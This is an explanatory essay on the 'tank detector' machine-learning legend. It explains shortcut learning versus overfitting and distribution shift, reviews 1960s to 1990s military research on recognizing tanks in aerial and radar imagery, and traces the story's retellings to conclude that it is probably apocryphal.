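# The Tank-Detector Story and Real Background Shortcuts in Target Recognition

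## The tank story and the terms needed to judge it

The tank story is an anecdote about machine learning. An army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and the network does very well, but it turns out to have learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Teachers, journalists and engineers have repeated the story since at least the early 1990s, usually as a warning that a program can give right answers for a reason that has nothing to do with its task. The warning is relevant to automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects or identifies military objects in sensor data, which armed forces have funded for decades. Every image this software receives includes background, which is everything besides the target, such as the ground, trees, sky and daylight. Engineers can measure how much a recognizer depends on this background, which radar engineers call clutter.

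### The story as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus printed it

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus gave the story its best-known form in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network from the late 1950s and 1960s. The army photographed a woods without tanks, then the same woods with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. Researchers trained a network to separate the two sets. It did this well, and the army was even more impressed when it correctly sorted pictures from each set that had been held out of training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures of the same woods, and the network failed totally on them. Someone eventually noticed that the training pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the ones with tanks on a sunny day, so the network had learned to tell a woods with shadows from one without.

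The experiment in the story is less careless than it sounds. The researchers photographed the same woods twice, so the network could not separate the two sets of pictures by place. But they did not control for the day, so everything that differed between the days, including the light, also differed between the pictures with tanks and those without. The final pictures also came from those woods, so they tested reliance on light rigorously but could not test reliance on terrain.

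The Dreyfuses, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, called the story a "legend" and used it in a philosophical argument. When a network makes an unexpected association, they wrote, one can say that it has failed to generalize, or equally well that it was using a different definition of what counts as the same type of thing all along. They concluded that a network would need the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialization to share the human sense of a proper generalization. Two badly matched sets of photographs are weak support for that conclusion, because a person who had never heard of tanks and was given the same sets without explanation might well sort them by the weather too.

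People keep telling the story because it illustrates a real hazard without mathematics and, as Kaufman observed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), because it lets the listener feel superior to the experts of the day. Fraser (1998), whose retelling circulated widely online, wrote that the story might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still lists it as *Incident 29*, with the words "potentially apocryphal".

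### Classifiers, labels and held-out tests

The network in the story is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one or more categories from a fixed list. Here the input is a photograph and the categories are "tank" and "no tank". A label is the correct category for an image, and somebody has to supply it. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. During training, the network processes a labeled image, and a learning algorithm compares the output with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training repeats these steps many times over the whole collection.

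The labels are the only instruction about what a tank looks like, and each label applies one word to a whole picture without marking the part it refers to. If the pictures labeled "tank" are exactly the ones taken on sunny days, labeling them "sunny" instead would produce the same training.

A high score on the training images proves little, since a network with enough weights can store the answers. Developers therefore set aside part of the collection before training. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives 10 to 30 percent as the usual share. In a held-out test, developers run the trained network on these unused images and count its correct answers. The result is normally an accuracy, the proportion of images that the network classifies correctly. It is best compared with the chance level, the accuracy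 of random guessing, which is 50% for two equally common categories and 10% for ten.

The held-out images are usually chosen at random. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a random split makes the training and held-out images samples from the same distribution, meaning the same range of possible images with the same probabilities. The Department of Defense likewise wants testers to verify that the parts are statistically similar. The test is then fair in the sense that the network's training has prepared it for what it faces. But any accidental pattern that runs through the whole collection also runs through both parts. In the tank story, a random split puts sunlit tanks in both the training set and the held-out set. A network that passes has found some pattern that holds throughout the collection, but the score doesn't show which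 one.

### What target recognition systems take in and give out

ATR systems work on several kinds of image. The tank story concerns ordinary photographs, which depend on daylight. Thermal infrared cameras record heat, and *YOLOatr* (2025) aims to recognize small objects against cluttered backgrounds in thermal images. Researchers have measured background effects most thoroughly in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAR can observe objects in nearly all weather and light. A radar recognizer could therefore hardly learn to detect sunshine, but its images do include echoes from the ground around a vehicle.

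What comes out of an ATR system is in the simplest case a position and a name. Zhou and colleagues call the finding of the position detection and the choice of the name classification. They describe a classical radar system, which they trace to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993, as a sequence of three steps:

- Pre-screening runs quickly over a large scene, discards the regions that obviously hold no target and passes on the rest as candidates.
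- Discrimination examines each candidate more closely and throws out false alarms that natural clutter has caused.
- Classification takes what remains and assigns a category, sometimes a very fine one (Zhou and colleagues give the example of telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330).

Much research concerns only the last step, in which the classifier names the target. This research uses chips, which are small images each cut out around a single target. A vehicle does not fill the rectangular chip, so the chip always includes some of the surrounding ground.

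The network in the tank story had a different and in one respect easier task. It gave a single yes-or-no answer for each photograph and did not have to locate the tank, so it could base its answer on any part of the picture or on the picture's overall brightness.

### Overfitting, shortcuts and distribution shift

Retellings of the story tend to conflate overfitting, shortcuts and distribution shift. These problems have different causes, and a test that detects one can miss another.

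Overfitting means that a classifier has fitted the peculiarities of its individual training images, so it does well on those images and badly on held-out images from the same collection. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in his 2008 version of the tank story, which is reproduced in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online collection of retellings. The researchers have 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without, and train a network on 100 of them. The network could get all 100 right by storing each one as a special case (photo 1 yes, photo 2 no, and so on). It could then only guess on the other 100, and would get about 50 right. Held-out tests are designed to expose this fault, and they do it well.

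A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the conditions where people will use the system. A classifier that relies on one passes the held-out test but fails on newly collected data in which the cue no longer goes with the label. In the Dreyfus version of the tank story, the shortcut is sunlight. Researchers also speak of the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

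Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules would have fitted the original pictures: one based on shape, one based on position, and one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. If all the test pictures follow the same arrangement, test scores cannot show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues add that the network could not have inferred from the training data which rule its makers intended.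 The Dreyfuses were at least right that the distinction between "tank" and "sunny" was in the researchers' minds and not in the photographs.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines a shortcut as a rule *r* that gives the same output as the intended rule *f* for every input in the training domain and has a shorter description than *f*. "Is the picture bright?" is a much shorter rule than "Is there a tank in it?", and the two gave the same answer for every picture in the story's first collection. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which the unwanted rule is often simpler but doesn't have to be.

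*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that in some versions of the story the network already fails on held-out pictures, which would be overfitting, but the teller blames the weather. If the held-out pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, those versions are inconsistent. The tanks in both sets would have been photographed in sunshine, so a network that had learned to recognize the weather would have passed.

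Official definitions can blur the same distinction. The Department of Defense defines overfitting as mistaking "random noise or accidental correlations" for a pattern, and it expects checks on unused data during training to help detect and correct the problem. These checks catch noise because it differs from one image to the next, but they will not catch a correlation that holds for every image in the collection, even an accidental one. The guidebook's entry on representativeness fits the tank photographs better. It covers whether features and labels go together in the data as they do in the intended mission environment. The photographs are unrepresentative because tanks in a real campaign also appear on cloudy days.

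Distribution shift is any difference between the images used to train and test a system and the images it processes in use. It describes the data, whereas overfitting and reliance on a shortcut describe what a classifier has learned. It can therefore affect a system that uses no shortcut. For example, a network that has properly learned what an army's vehicles look like may fail after the army repaints them. According to the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's note *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Russian forces have put vivid stripes on military vehicles to confuse the image recognition of Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explained there that the paint makes the vehicles unlike the classifier's training images. The note gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown from this source. In the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting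 AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a speaker put the accuracy of one targeting algorithm on unfamiliar data at "maybe about 25 percent". Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, attributes failures of this sort to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others, an explanation that also doesn't require a shortcut.

A poor result on a new collection is therefore ambiguous. The classifier may have relied on the old background, or the targets may look different from the new angle or in the new paint. A good result can also mislead. If the researchers in the story had photographed another woods, again with the tanks in sunshine and the trees without tanks under cloud, a network that relied on the weather could have passed again. To find a shortcut, a tester has to change the suspected cue and keep the target the same.

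### Two questions

Papers, project reports and the memories of people who were there can help establish whether the event in the tank story took place, but a laboratory result cannot. Experiments can test whether image recognizers come to depend on the surroundings of their targets, and the answer would be the same if nobody had ever told the story. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. For instance, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman deliberately collected bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests and obtained a classifier that relied on brightness. This shows that the failure can occur, but not whether it ever happened to an army. The historical search can start with research on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs, which a US Army agency funded in the early 1960s.

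## Military-funded research on finding tanks in aerial photographs, 1960s to 1990s

By the early 1960s, reconnaissance aircraft were bringing back more film than photo interpreters could comfortably examine. The US Army, Navy and Air Force paid several companies and laboratories to work on machines that would screen the film by picking out frames that probably contained something of military interest, so that a person could look at them. Rosenfeld (1962), who worked for Budd Electronics, proposed detecting figures of given shapes and sizes in each photograph and extracting information about the image's texture, which describes the ground at least as much as anything standing on it.

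The electronics of the time could not process a whole photograph in full detail, so engineers had to decide what to discard. Those decisions largely determined how much lighting and terrain could affect a machine's output.

### Philco's tank recognizer

The project that most resembles the tank story took place at Philco, an electronics company with a laboratory in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, described a two-level statistical procedure for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal recalled the project in a 1991 foreword, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes at length. The targets were tanks, and an Army agency paid for the work, which was done in 1962 and 1963.

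An early project report by Harley, Bryan, Kanal and colleagues dealt with preparing the photographs. The engineers wanted to correct for differences in altitude and brightness before any recognition began, and one of their tools was the Laplacian, a filter that compares each point of an image with its neighbors. In its simplest digital form, it adds up the brightness *I* of the four adjoining points and subtracts four times the brightness of the point itself:

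*L* = *I*(left) + *I*(right) + *I*(above) + *I*(below) − 4 × *I*(center)

If a brighter day adds the same amount *c* to every point, the first four terms grow by 4*c* in total and the last term subtracts an extra 4*c*, so *L* stays the same. Harley and colleagues wrote that the filter "eliminates absolute brightness scale", along with gradual changes of brightness across the picture, which they considered unimportant for screening.

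Some effects of weather remain after filtering. Direct sun casts shadows, whose edges are abrupt changes in brightness that the Laplacian emphasizes. Sunlight also increases contrast, which makes *L* larger at edges. A recognizer working on filtered images could not simply have measured the total light in a scene, but it could in principle have responded to shadows, as the network does in the Dreyfus version of the story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* adds that the lighting in Philco's photographs appears to have been similar throughout, in which case there was little difference in weather to learn.

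The recognizer consisted of threshold units. A threshold unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and switches on if the sum exceeds a set value. Each unit in the first level received one small patch of the image, and neighboring patches overlapped. Kanal called these units "feature logics" because they registered local features, which might belong to part of a tank. Their outputs went to a level of decision units, which fed another level that produced the final answer.

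Kanal's team at Philco calculated the weights for each level of this network from the statistics of sample images, some of the target and some of other things. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced a few years earlier, instead adjusted its weights repeatedly in response to its mistakes, as modern networks do. Kanal found the published method for training several layers this way "murky", with no proof that it would ever settle on an answer. He still favored the statistical approach a decade later. In a 1972 survey, which Agrawala reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Kanal judged a statistical method that R. A. Fisher published in 1936 far superior to perceptron-type learning. Fisher's method chooses the weights that best separate the averages of two groups, relative to the spread within each group.

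Calculated weights give no more protection against a shortcut than trained ones, because both reflect whatever separates the two sets of sample images.

Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army agency to classify the final reports of the previously unclassified project, so the team could not publish those results. The team's promised funding went to a group working on coherent optical filtering, which uses light rather than electronic circuits to compare patterns. Kanal's account of the project's success is therefore a developer's recollection from almost thirty years later. The 1964 paper mentions neither a failure nor a trial on photographs from a later collection, though *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that the paper's image counts are similar to those in the story. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered making the objection about bright and dim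 pictures in the 1960s, in response to a talk on research of this kind, possibly Philco's.

### The perceptron, CONFLEX and SRI

Other groups were working on the same problem. According to the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), a planning staff attended briefings in March 1963 on two learning machines that might interpret photographs. The first, the perceptron, had been under development since 1958. By then its developers used it only for the final recognition step and put most of their effort into finding, isolating and standardizing the objects beforehand. The second, CONFLEX I ("conditioned reflex computer"), had grown out of an Air Force study contract from late 1960, and its prototype was finished by November 1962. At the briefing, CONFLEX I learned to identify pictures of people, which impressed the staff. They also noted that one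 of the two programs, evidently the perceptron, would end in June because the Navy could no longer fund it.

A technical paper attached to the memorandum explains why the preparation took so much effort. Simple machines could already recognize stylized silhouettes of objects of military interest. In a real photograph, objects vary in size, touch one another, merge with each other's shadows or have vague outlines. Somebody has to determine where each object begins and ends before a machine can classify its shape, which engineers call the segmentation problem.

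The paper's solution was to compare each point with its immediate surroundings. A computer program drew a square frame around the point, calculated the average brightness *m* and the standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) of the points along the frame, and compared *m* with the brightness *A* of the point in the middle. It marked the point as part of an object if

|*A* − *m*| ≥ max(1, *K*σ)

with *K* set to 2. In other words, the point had to be lighter or darker than the frame by at least two standard deviations, and by at least one step on the brightness scale. The size of the frame made a difference. In the sample photograph, a group of buildings came out best with a frame 16 points wide, broke into pieces with a frame of 8 and ran together with a frame of 32. A seaplane ramp appeared only with the largest frame. A second method, which the engineers were testing at the same time, traced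 the edges of objects, closed the gaps and filled in the outlines.

Both methods produced black shapes on white, and the recognizer received nothing else. Most of the texture of the surrounding ground disappeared. Uniform extra brightness could not affect the first method, because it changes *A* and *m* equally. Shadows could still distort the shapes. A later stage deliberately used the surroundings. If the machine had found aircraft near a runway and a group of buildings, it would combine these results and report an airfield. The engineers also expected terrain to help with identification. Because they chose this evidence themselves, they would have known that the machine was using it.

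SRI, then the Stanford Research Institute, simplified the photographs by other means for the Army Signal Research and Development Laboratory. In a report that SRI put online in 2021, Brain, Rosen and colleagues described using graphic-arts techniques to remove the gray tones from aerial photographs and produce solid outlines. They also surveyed electronic methods of pattern recognition and built a small machine with units connected in parallel for feasibility studies. In 1963 members of the group presented a "large self-contained learning machine". Reducing a photograph to black and white discards most of the information about illumination. But someone still has to choose the gray level at which black begins, and if that level is fixed, a darker exposure turns more of the ground black.

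### The slit-scanner tests of 1966

*Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) contains detailed results for tanks. The CIA released it in 2005 without the engineers' names. The engineers had planned to use CONFLEX I, but its disc memory failed, so they simulated it on two general-purpose computers. They mainly wanted to show that a machine's accuracy need not depend on where a target lies in the picture or which way it points.

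The engineers used a scanner with a narrow slit. As the slit sweeps across a photographic transparency, a sensor records the total light passing through the slit at each moment. Moving an object to one side makes the same wave shape appear earlier or later in the signal. With slits at many angles, turning the object changes little except the order of the wave shapes. By ignoring when each wave shape occurred, the engineers could describe a picture in a way that didn't depend on the object's position or rotation.

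The system used for tanks had ten electronic filters, which compared the signal with ten reference curves, usually sine waves. A counter on each filter recorded how often the match exceeded a threshold, so ten counts described the whole picture. A computer program then converted each count into 100 values of +1 or −1, with a count of half the maximum giving fifty of each. It multiplied these 1,000 values by adjustable weights and added the products, and the sign of the sum determined the class. The weights started at zero. Whenever the sum for a training sample had the wrong sign or was too small to be decisive, the program changed the weights, repeating this until it made no more errors.

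The engineers then tested the program on images they had not used to train it. The targets were tanks, and the background was natural terrain and other man-made objects. The program correctly classified 88.9% of the tank samples and 61.4% of the background samples, or 84.3% of all samples.

The overall figure looks better than it is. It is a weighted average, so the three percentages reveal how many of the test samples were tanks. If that share is *p*, then

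0.889*p* + 0.614(1 − *p*) = 0.843

and *p* comes to about 0.83. A machine that ignored the pictures and answered "tank" every time would have scored about 83%, only about one percentage point less.

The program had nevertheless learned something, because it classified three in five background samples correctly, while a machine that always answers "tank" would get them all wrong. Weighting the two classes equally gives the program an accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for the machine that always answers "tank". A screening machine may also reasonably lean toward reporting a target. The engineers argued that missing a target is usually worse than raising a false alarm, and gave the missiles in Cuba as their example.

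The engineers tested a second system, which analyzed the frequencies in the scanner's signal, on a more even mix of 471 target and 408 background samples. The targets included roads and buildings as well as tanks. This test was less demanding in another way, because the engineers combined results on new images with results on rotated or shifted versions of the training images.

| Test | Targets correct | Background correct | Overall | Score for always answering "target" |
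|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten filters, tanks | 88.9% | 61.4% | 84.3% | about 83% |
| Frequency analysis, various targets | 76.9% | 63.2% | 70.5% | 53.6% |

In one comparison, between runways and orchards, the second system correctly identified 96.7% of the orchards but only 16.7% of the runways, so it was labeling nearly everything an orchard.

None of these figures shows whether the tank program was responding to tanks or to their surroundings. The engineers had selected images in which the target took up about a tenth of the frame. The slit collected light from everything along its length, so the ground contributed to nearly every part of the signal. Overall brightness probably had little influence, because the filters used a form of statistical correlation whose standard version ignores a signal's average level. The filters had no such correction for vegetation, shadows or roads. The engineers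 listed context, which they defined as "the surrounding imagery", among the variations that still needed checking.

The engineers also mentioned that some of the target pictures included opaque edges and "auxiliary information". If tank pictures had such edges more often than background pictures did, the program could have used the edges as a shortcut. But the engineers did not report how often the edges occurred in either class or test the program without them, so the results do not prove that it used this shortcut.

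The rotation test also could not show whether the program relied on the tanks or their surroundings. The engineers turned a second set of tank pictures to four positions and got 45 of 50, 45 of 52, 45 of 52 and 43 of 52 right. The differences between positions were not statistically significant. However, turning a picture also turns its trees, shadows and opaque edges, and the scanner was designed to produce much the same description of them at any angle. A program that relied on the surroundings would therefore have passed just as easily.

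The engineers suspected that "over-training" caused some of the errors, because the program had continued until it classified even very poor examples correctly. This is a form of overfitting, a separate fault from reliance on the background.

Weather left measurable traces on reconnaissance film. In *Density Discrimination for Printer Utilization Study*, Manevitz, Edie and Sebestyen used a Semi-Automatic Target Recognition Device to estimate cloud cover on film supplied by the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. Three of the six measurements they tried were effective. This suggests that equipment designed to find targets could also tell a cloudy picture from a clear one, though it was not a shortcut, because the users intended the device to detect cloud.

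In an appendix to the *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, the engineers complained about how their industry tested its machines. Each company seemed to choose photographs that suited its device, "since good results promote any program". They asked for a common film library with many examples of each target, covering different environments, seasons, scales and film qualities. They thought research needed several hundred examples for each of several hundred classes. With such a library, a company could have trained its machine on summer film and tested it on winter film, which would have been much closer to a test for shortcuts than anything the engineers could do in 1966.

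### Infrared systems and shared collections

In the 1970s much of the research moved to thermal infrared cameras, which work without daylight. In *Object Detection in Infrared Images*, Milgram and Rosenfeld developed methods for finding tanks and trucks for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Army's Night Vision Laboratory. They assumed that a target appears as a uniform hot region against a uniform, cooler background. Their model used the gray level at each point, which represents heat, and the strength of any edge there. Points with weak edges lie inside the target or the background, so their gray levels should form two peaks. A threshold between the peaks separates hot targets from the cooler background.

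This approach includes the background in the model from the start, and its assumption is easy to inspect. An engineer can predict that the method will perform poorly when a vehicle has stood cold all night or when the sun has heated nearby rocks. Such failures can occur without any learning by the machine. Other infrared systems of the period compared the pixels in an inner window with those in a surrounding window, much as the 1963 program had compared a point with its frame.

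Outsiders could seldom check how well any of this worked. In the preface to *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Agrawala wrote that only the recognition of printed characters, blood cells and isolated spoken words had reached commercial use. Only printed character recognition had fully documented case histories. Descriptions of most of the newer commercial systems often left out crucial details that companies wanted to protect. Security classification similarly limited what outsiders could learn about Philco's military work.

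Multilayer neural networks returned to favor in the late 1980s. In November 1995 the journal *Neural Networks* devoted a special issue of more than 350 pages to automatic target recognition (ATR), according to VisionBib's bibliography *Target recognition*. These networks need many labeled images, and shared collections began to provide them. In November 1993 researchers recorded military vehicles at Fort Carson, an Army post in Colorado, using color photographs, infrared images and laser-radar images, which measure distance. Using several sensors helps separate some of the possible cues, since a passing cloud changes a color photograph but barely affects a measured distance. It does not help with terrain, because every sensor faced the same ground, and randomly held-out test images would have shown that ground too. The same problem arose with MSTAR, the radar collection that became the standard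 test for ATR.

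## Whether the story happened

Nobody has produced a paper, a project report or a first-hand witness to show that an army's network mistook weather for tanks. The only known sources are a few late recollections, a 1991 television program and a long series of retellings. The writer Gwern Branwen searched for an original on and off for years and collected most of these sources in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

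### Recollections of the years before 1991

The earliest event that anyone has connected with the story is a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described it in an email to Eliezer Yudkowsky on February 26, 2013, in which he said that the story "comes from me". He remembered a speaker explaining how a "random net" could learn to detect the tanks in a picture. Fredkin remembered standing up and saying that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

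Fredkin had good reason to be in that audience. His company, Information International, was in Los Angeles and worked on digitizing images, often for military purposes, as Branwen points out. But in his email Fredkin didn't name the speaker or the speaker's employer, dated the meeting only to "about half a century ago", and didn't claim that anyone had checked his suggestion. Branwen argues that Fredkin would have heard of any proof, because the field was small and he knew the people in it, and would have mentioned it. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether somebody showed the suggestion to be wrong or nobody looked into it. By 2013, printed versions of the story had also been in circulation for two decades and could have influenced his memory.

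In October 2017 Chris Brew recalled hearing the story in 1984 "with pigeons instead of neural nets". If he had the year right, people were telling the anecdote well before it reached print, and it was not yet always about a machine.

An anonymous reader told Branwen that a lecturer had told the tank story in 1990. The reader also remembered an article or textbook from that time about a DARPA-funded project to tell Russian, European and American tanks apart. The program had learned to find trees, because the American tanks stood on open ground and the Russian ones in forests. In 2015, a Reddit user gave a related account of the US Army testing image-recognition seekers for missiles in the 1980s. The seekers had excellent results on NATO tanks in the forests of northern Germany, but they also counted other vehicles there as hits and failed to detect tanks on desert ranges.

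In both of these accounts the cue is terrain, which is rare among the retellings, and an engineer would find them easier to believe than the sunny-day version. Neither comes with a project name, a date or a document.

### From television to textbooks

The first telling with a reliable date is in the fourth episode, on artificial intelligence, of the BBC's history of computing, *The Dream Machine*. The series was shown in the United States as *The Machine That Changed the World*. CosmoLearning's *The Machine that Changed the World*, an outline of the series, lists "tank recognition failure". Branwen dates the episode to November 8, 1991, while Plex's *The Thinking Machine* gives December 7. ACMI's *The Thinking machine*, a museum catalog entry, confirms the year, and TheTVDB's *The Thinking Machine* (2010) dates the American broadcast to April 27, 1992.

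Branwen infers from the episode that Hubert Dreyfus was telling the story by 1990 or 1991. Plex lists both Dreyfus and Marvin Minsky of MIT as interviewees. Minsky told his own version twenty years later.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" when they printed it in 1992. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it that year in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words. He changed the woods to a forest and "the early days of the perceptron" to "the early days of this work", and he dropped the word "legend", as Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks*. A reader of the book would have taken the story for history. Neither text cites a source. The book was a revision of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which does not contain the story. Dreyfus, a determined critic of AI, would probably have used the anecdote in 1972 if he had known it, but its absence is weak evidence that he didn't,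 because he may have had no place for it.

Scientists picked the story up from television as well. Goodacre, Neal and Kell told it in a 1994 tutorial for chemists and credited the BBC program *Horizon*. They may have misremembered the title of the 1991 series, or the BBC may have told the story twice. A 2000 book by Hugh Cartwright repeats their account so closely that Branwen suspects he quoted it directly.

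On September 12, 1994, Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote to RISKS Digest, an internet forum on the dangers of computers, about whether lenders could hide illegal discrimination inside a neural network. He argued that developers should document how a network performs on held-out data and be accountable for any bias it has acquired. He then told the tank story, in which a US defense contractor's network passes that kind of test. It finds even camouflaged tanks, but does no better than chance on new images from the client, because the original tank pictures differed from the others in average intensity. Pereira called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether anybody knew if it had happened, but Branwen's collection contains no answer.

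Fraser supplied many of the details that people now remember. In his 1998 version, set in the 1980s, the Pentagon wants to put a camera on each of its tanks to warn the crew of threats. The researchers take 200 photographs and lock half of them in a vault. Fraser also put the tanks under cloud, whereas the Dreyfuses and Fredkin had them in sunshine.

These details help to show who copied whom. Null and Lobur's textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture* (2003) has the same 200 photographs, the same cloudy tanks and the same joke, that the authorities were now the "proud owner" of a costly machine for detecting sunshine. Fraser had warned that the story might be apocryphal, but Null and Lobur presented it as a research project that the US military had carried out. Yudkowsky's 2008 version uses the same numbers and weather, though he said he had never found an original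 source. All three versions may go back to one web page, so they do not count as three independent sources.

Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) reported that almost everyone who worked on neural networks had heard the story. The article told it, as possibly apocryphal, right after noting that skeptics who wanted to hold down military funding pointed to neural networks' failures. Some of the people who repeated the story could therefore use it to argue against funding. Others trusted their teachers. In a 2017 Hacker News discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, one reader recalled learning the story as an undergraduate from a professor who believed it.

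Minsky told his version in an interview recorded in January 2011, after a similar story about music. An Italian friend had trained a perceptron to tell scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the data and saw that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to tell the sets apart, because one set had single whole notes there and the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and agreed. Minsky then said that something similar had happened at an American research institution, where a perceptron separated pictures of a forest with camouflaged tanks from pictures without them. A few hours later, the researchers discovered that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, which made one set slightly darker.

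Minsky's account of the music perceptron in the interview is more credible than his account of the tanks. He knew the perceptron's owner and found the flaw himself. For the tanks he gave no institution, names or date, and he did not claim to have been there. If he remembered the chorales correctly, an early perceptron did learn a shortcut, though its task involved sheet music rather than tanks.

### Eight versions compared

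Other tellers changed the setting, the task or the ending. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moved the story to the 1991 Gulf War and had the network steer unmanned tanks. N. Katherine Hayles, in a 2006 essay, had the network distinguish real tanks from plywood ones. Gordon Rugg's 2007 statistics textbook set the story among NATO researchers, and Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI (2012) replaced the weather with the time of day.

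| Telling | Whose tanks | Telltale cue | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Not stated | Shadows (tanks in sunshine) | New pictures of the same woods |
| Pereira in RISKS Digest, 1994 | Not stated | Average brightness | New images from the client |
| Fraser, 1998 | Not stated | Color of the sky (tanks under cloud) | New pictures for the Pentagon |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy | Flattering photographs under blue sky against blurred spy pictures | Unmanned tanks fired at everything or nothing |
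| Hayles, 2006 | Not stated (real tanks and plywood copies) | Clouds | A third set, with both kinds in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact | Arizona sunshine against gray winter steppe | A failed demonstration for the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | Not stated | Film development | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | The army's own | Angle of the shadows (tanks in the morning) | The network reported a tank that a dune hid completely |

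In most versions of the story, the network has to detect whether a tank is present, but in the Rice, Hayles and Rugg versions every picture contains a tank or a copy of one, and the network has to identify which kind. Tomaso Poggio of MIT told a similar version to the *New York Times* in 2017, with American tanks on a sunny day and Russian tanks on a cloudy one.

### The searches for an original

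Kaufman looked for the source in 2015 and concluded, for three reasons, that somebody had probably made the story up. The earliest texts already call it a legend or possibly apocryphal, even though he assumed that the event could have happened only five to ten years before 1992. The story also flatters the listener at the expense of experts. Finally, many people would have worked on such a project, but none had come forward to correct the record.

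He withdrew his first reason, about dates, in 2017, after a reader pointed him to Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper on the Philco tank recognizer and he realized that research of this kind was much older than he had thought. The third reason also needs qualifying, since Fredkin had come forward in 2013, though he remembered an objection from the audience rather than a failed trial. A comment under *Detecting Tanks* mentions a doctoral supervisor who seemed to have more direct knowledge. Another reader asked for details, but none appear there.

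The Fort Carson collection is too late to be the original. A participant in the online discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences* suggested it, but its images date from November 1993, when the story had already been on television and in print. Defense One describes neural-network projects from the funding boom of the 1990s, and most of those are also too late. The Gulf War of early 1991 came just before the broadcast, but it is too late if either Brew or the student of 1990 remembered correctly.

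Branwen's case against the story begins with its citations. When people who tell the story cite a source at all, it is a fairly recent one, such as Dreyfus, and the citations go back no further. Stories based on real events usually leave more evidence. Branwen compares the tank story to the popular claim that the founders of AI, at their 1956 Dartmouth workshop, expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That claim is false, but it can be traced to the 1955 proposal for the workshop, in which the organizers hoped only that ten people could make a significant advance on some of the problems in two months. Nobody has found a comparable document for the tank story.

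The second reason to doubt the story is that its versions differ. Branwen lists thirteen points of disagreement, including the decade, the country, the landscape, whether the camera was on the ground or on a satellite, and whether the learner was a neural network. The story also has the usual marks of an urban legend: a neat moral, a respected institution, and a source who is always a friend of a friend.

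The variation between versions shows that people have passed the story on carelessly, so the 200 photographs and the vault are unreliable details. It is weaker evidence that the event never happened than it seems, because people distort true stories too, as the Dartmouth example illustrates. The missing citations are stronger evidence, because one good source would be enough to defend the story, and tellers have had more than thirty years to produce it.

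The story's entry in the AI Incident Database does not establish that the incident happened, since *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, one of the reports attached to the entry, concludes that it probably never did.

### How a question could have become an event

Branwen proposes that the story grew out of Fredkin's remark, in roughly these steps:

1. Kanal and Randall present their early work on tanks in aerial photographs at some point between 1960 and 1963, and Fredkin attends the talk.
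2. Fredkin asks whether the network has learned brightness, and nobody can answer on the spot.
3. Fredkin or another listener repeats the exchange as a good example of a flaw in such research. As others pass it on, the suggestion that the network might have measured brightness becomes a report that it did.
4. The Army classifies Philco's final reports and the money goes to another group, so the team publishes nothing that would contradict the rumor.
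5. The anecdote now lacks an account of how the researchers found out, and tellers make one up.
6. A version reaches Dreyfus, who puts it into print, and later writers take their details from him.

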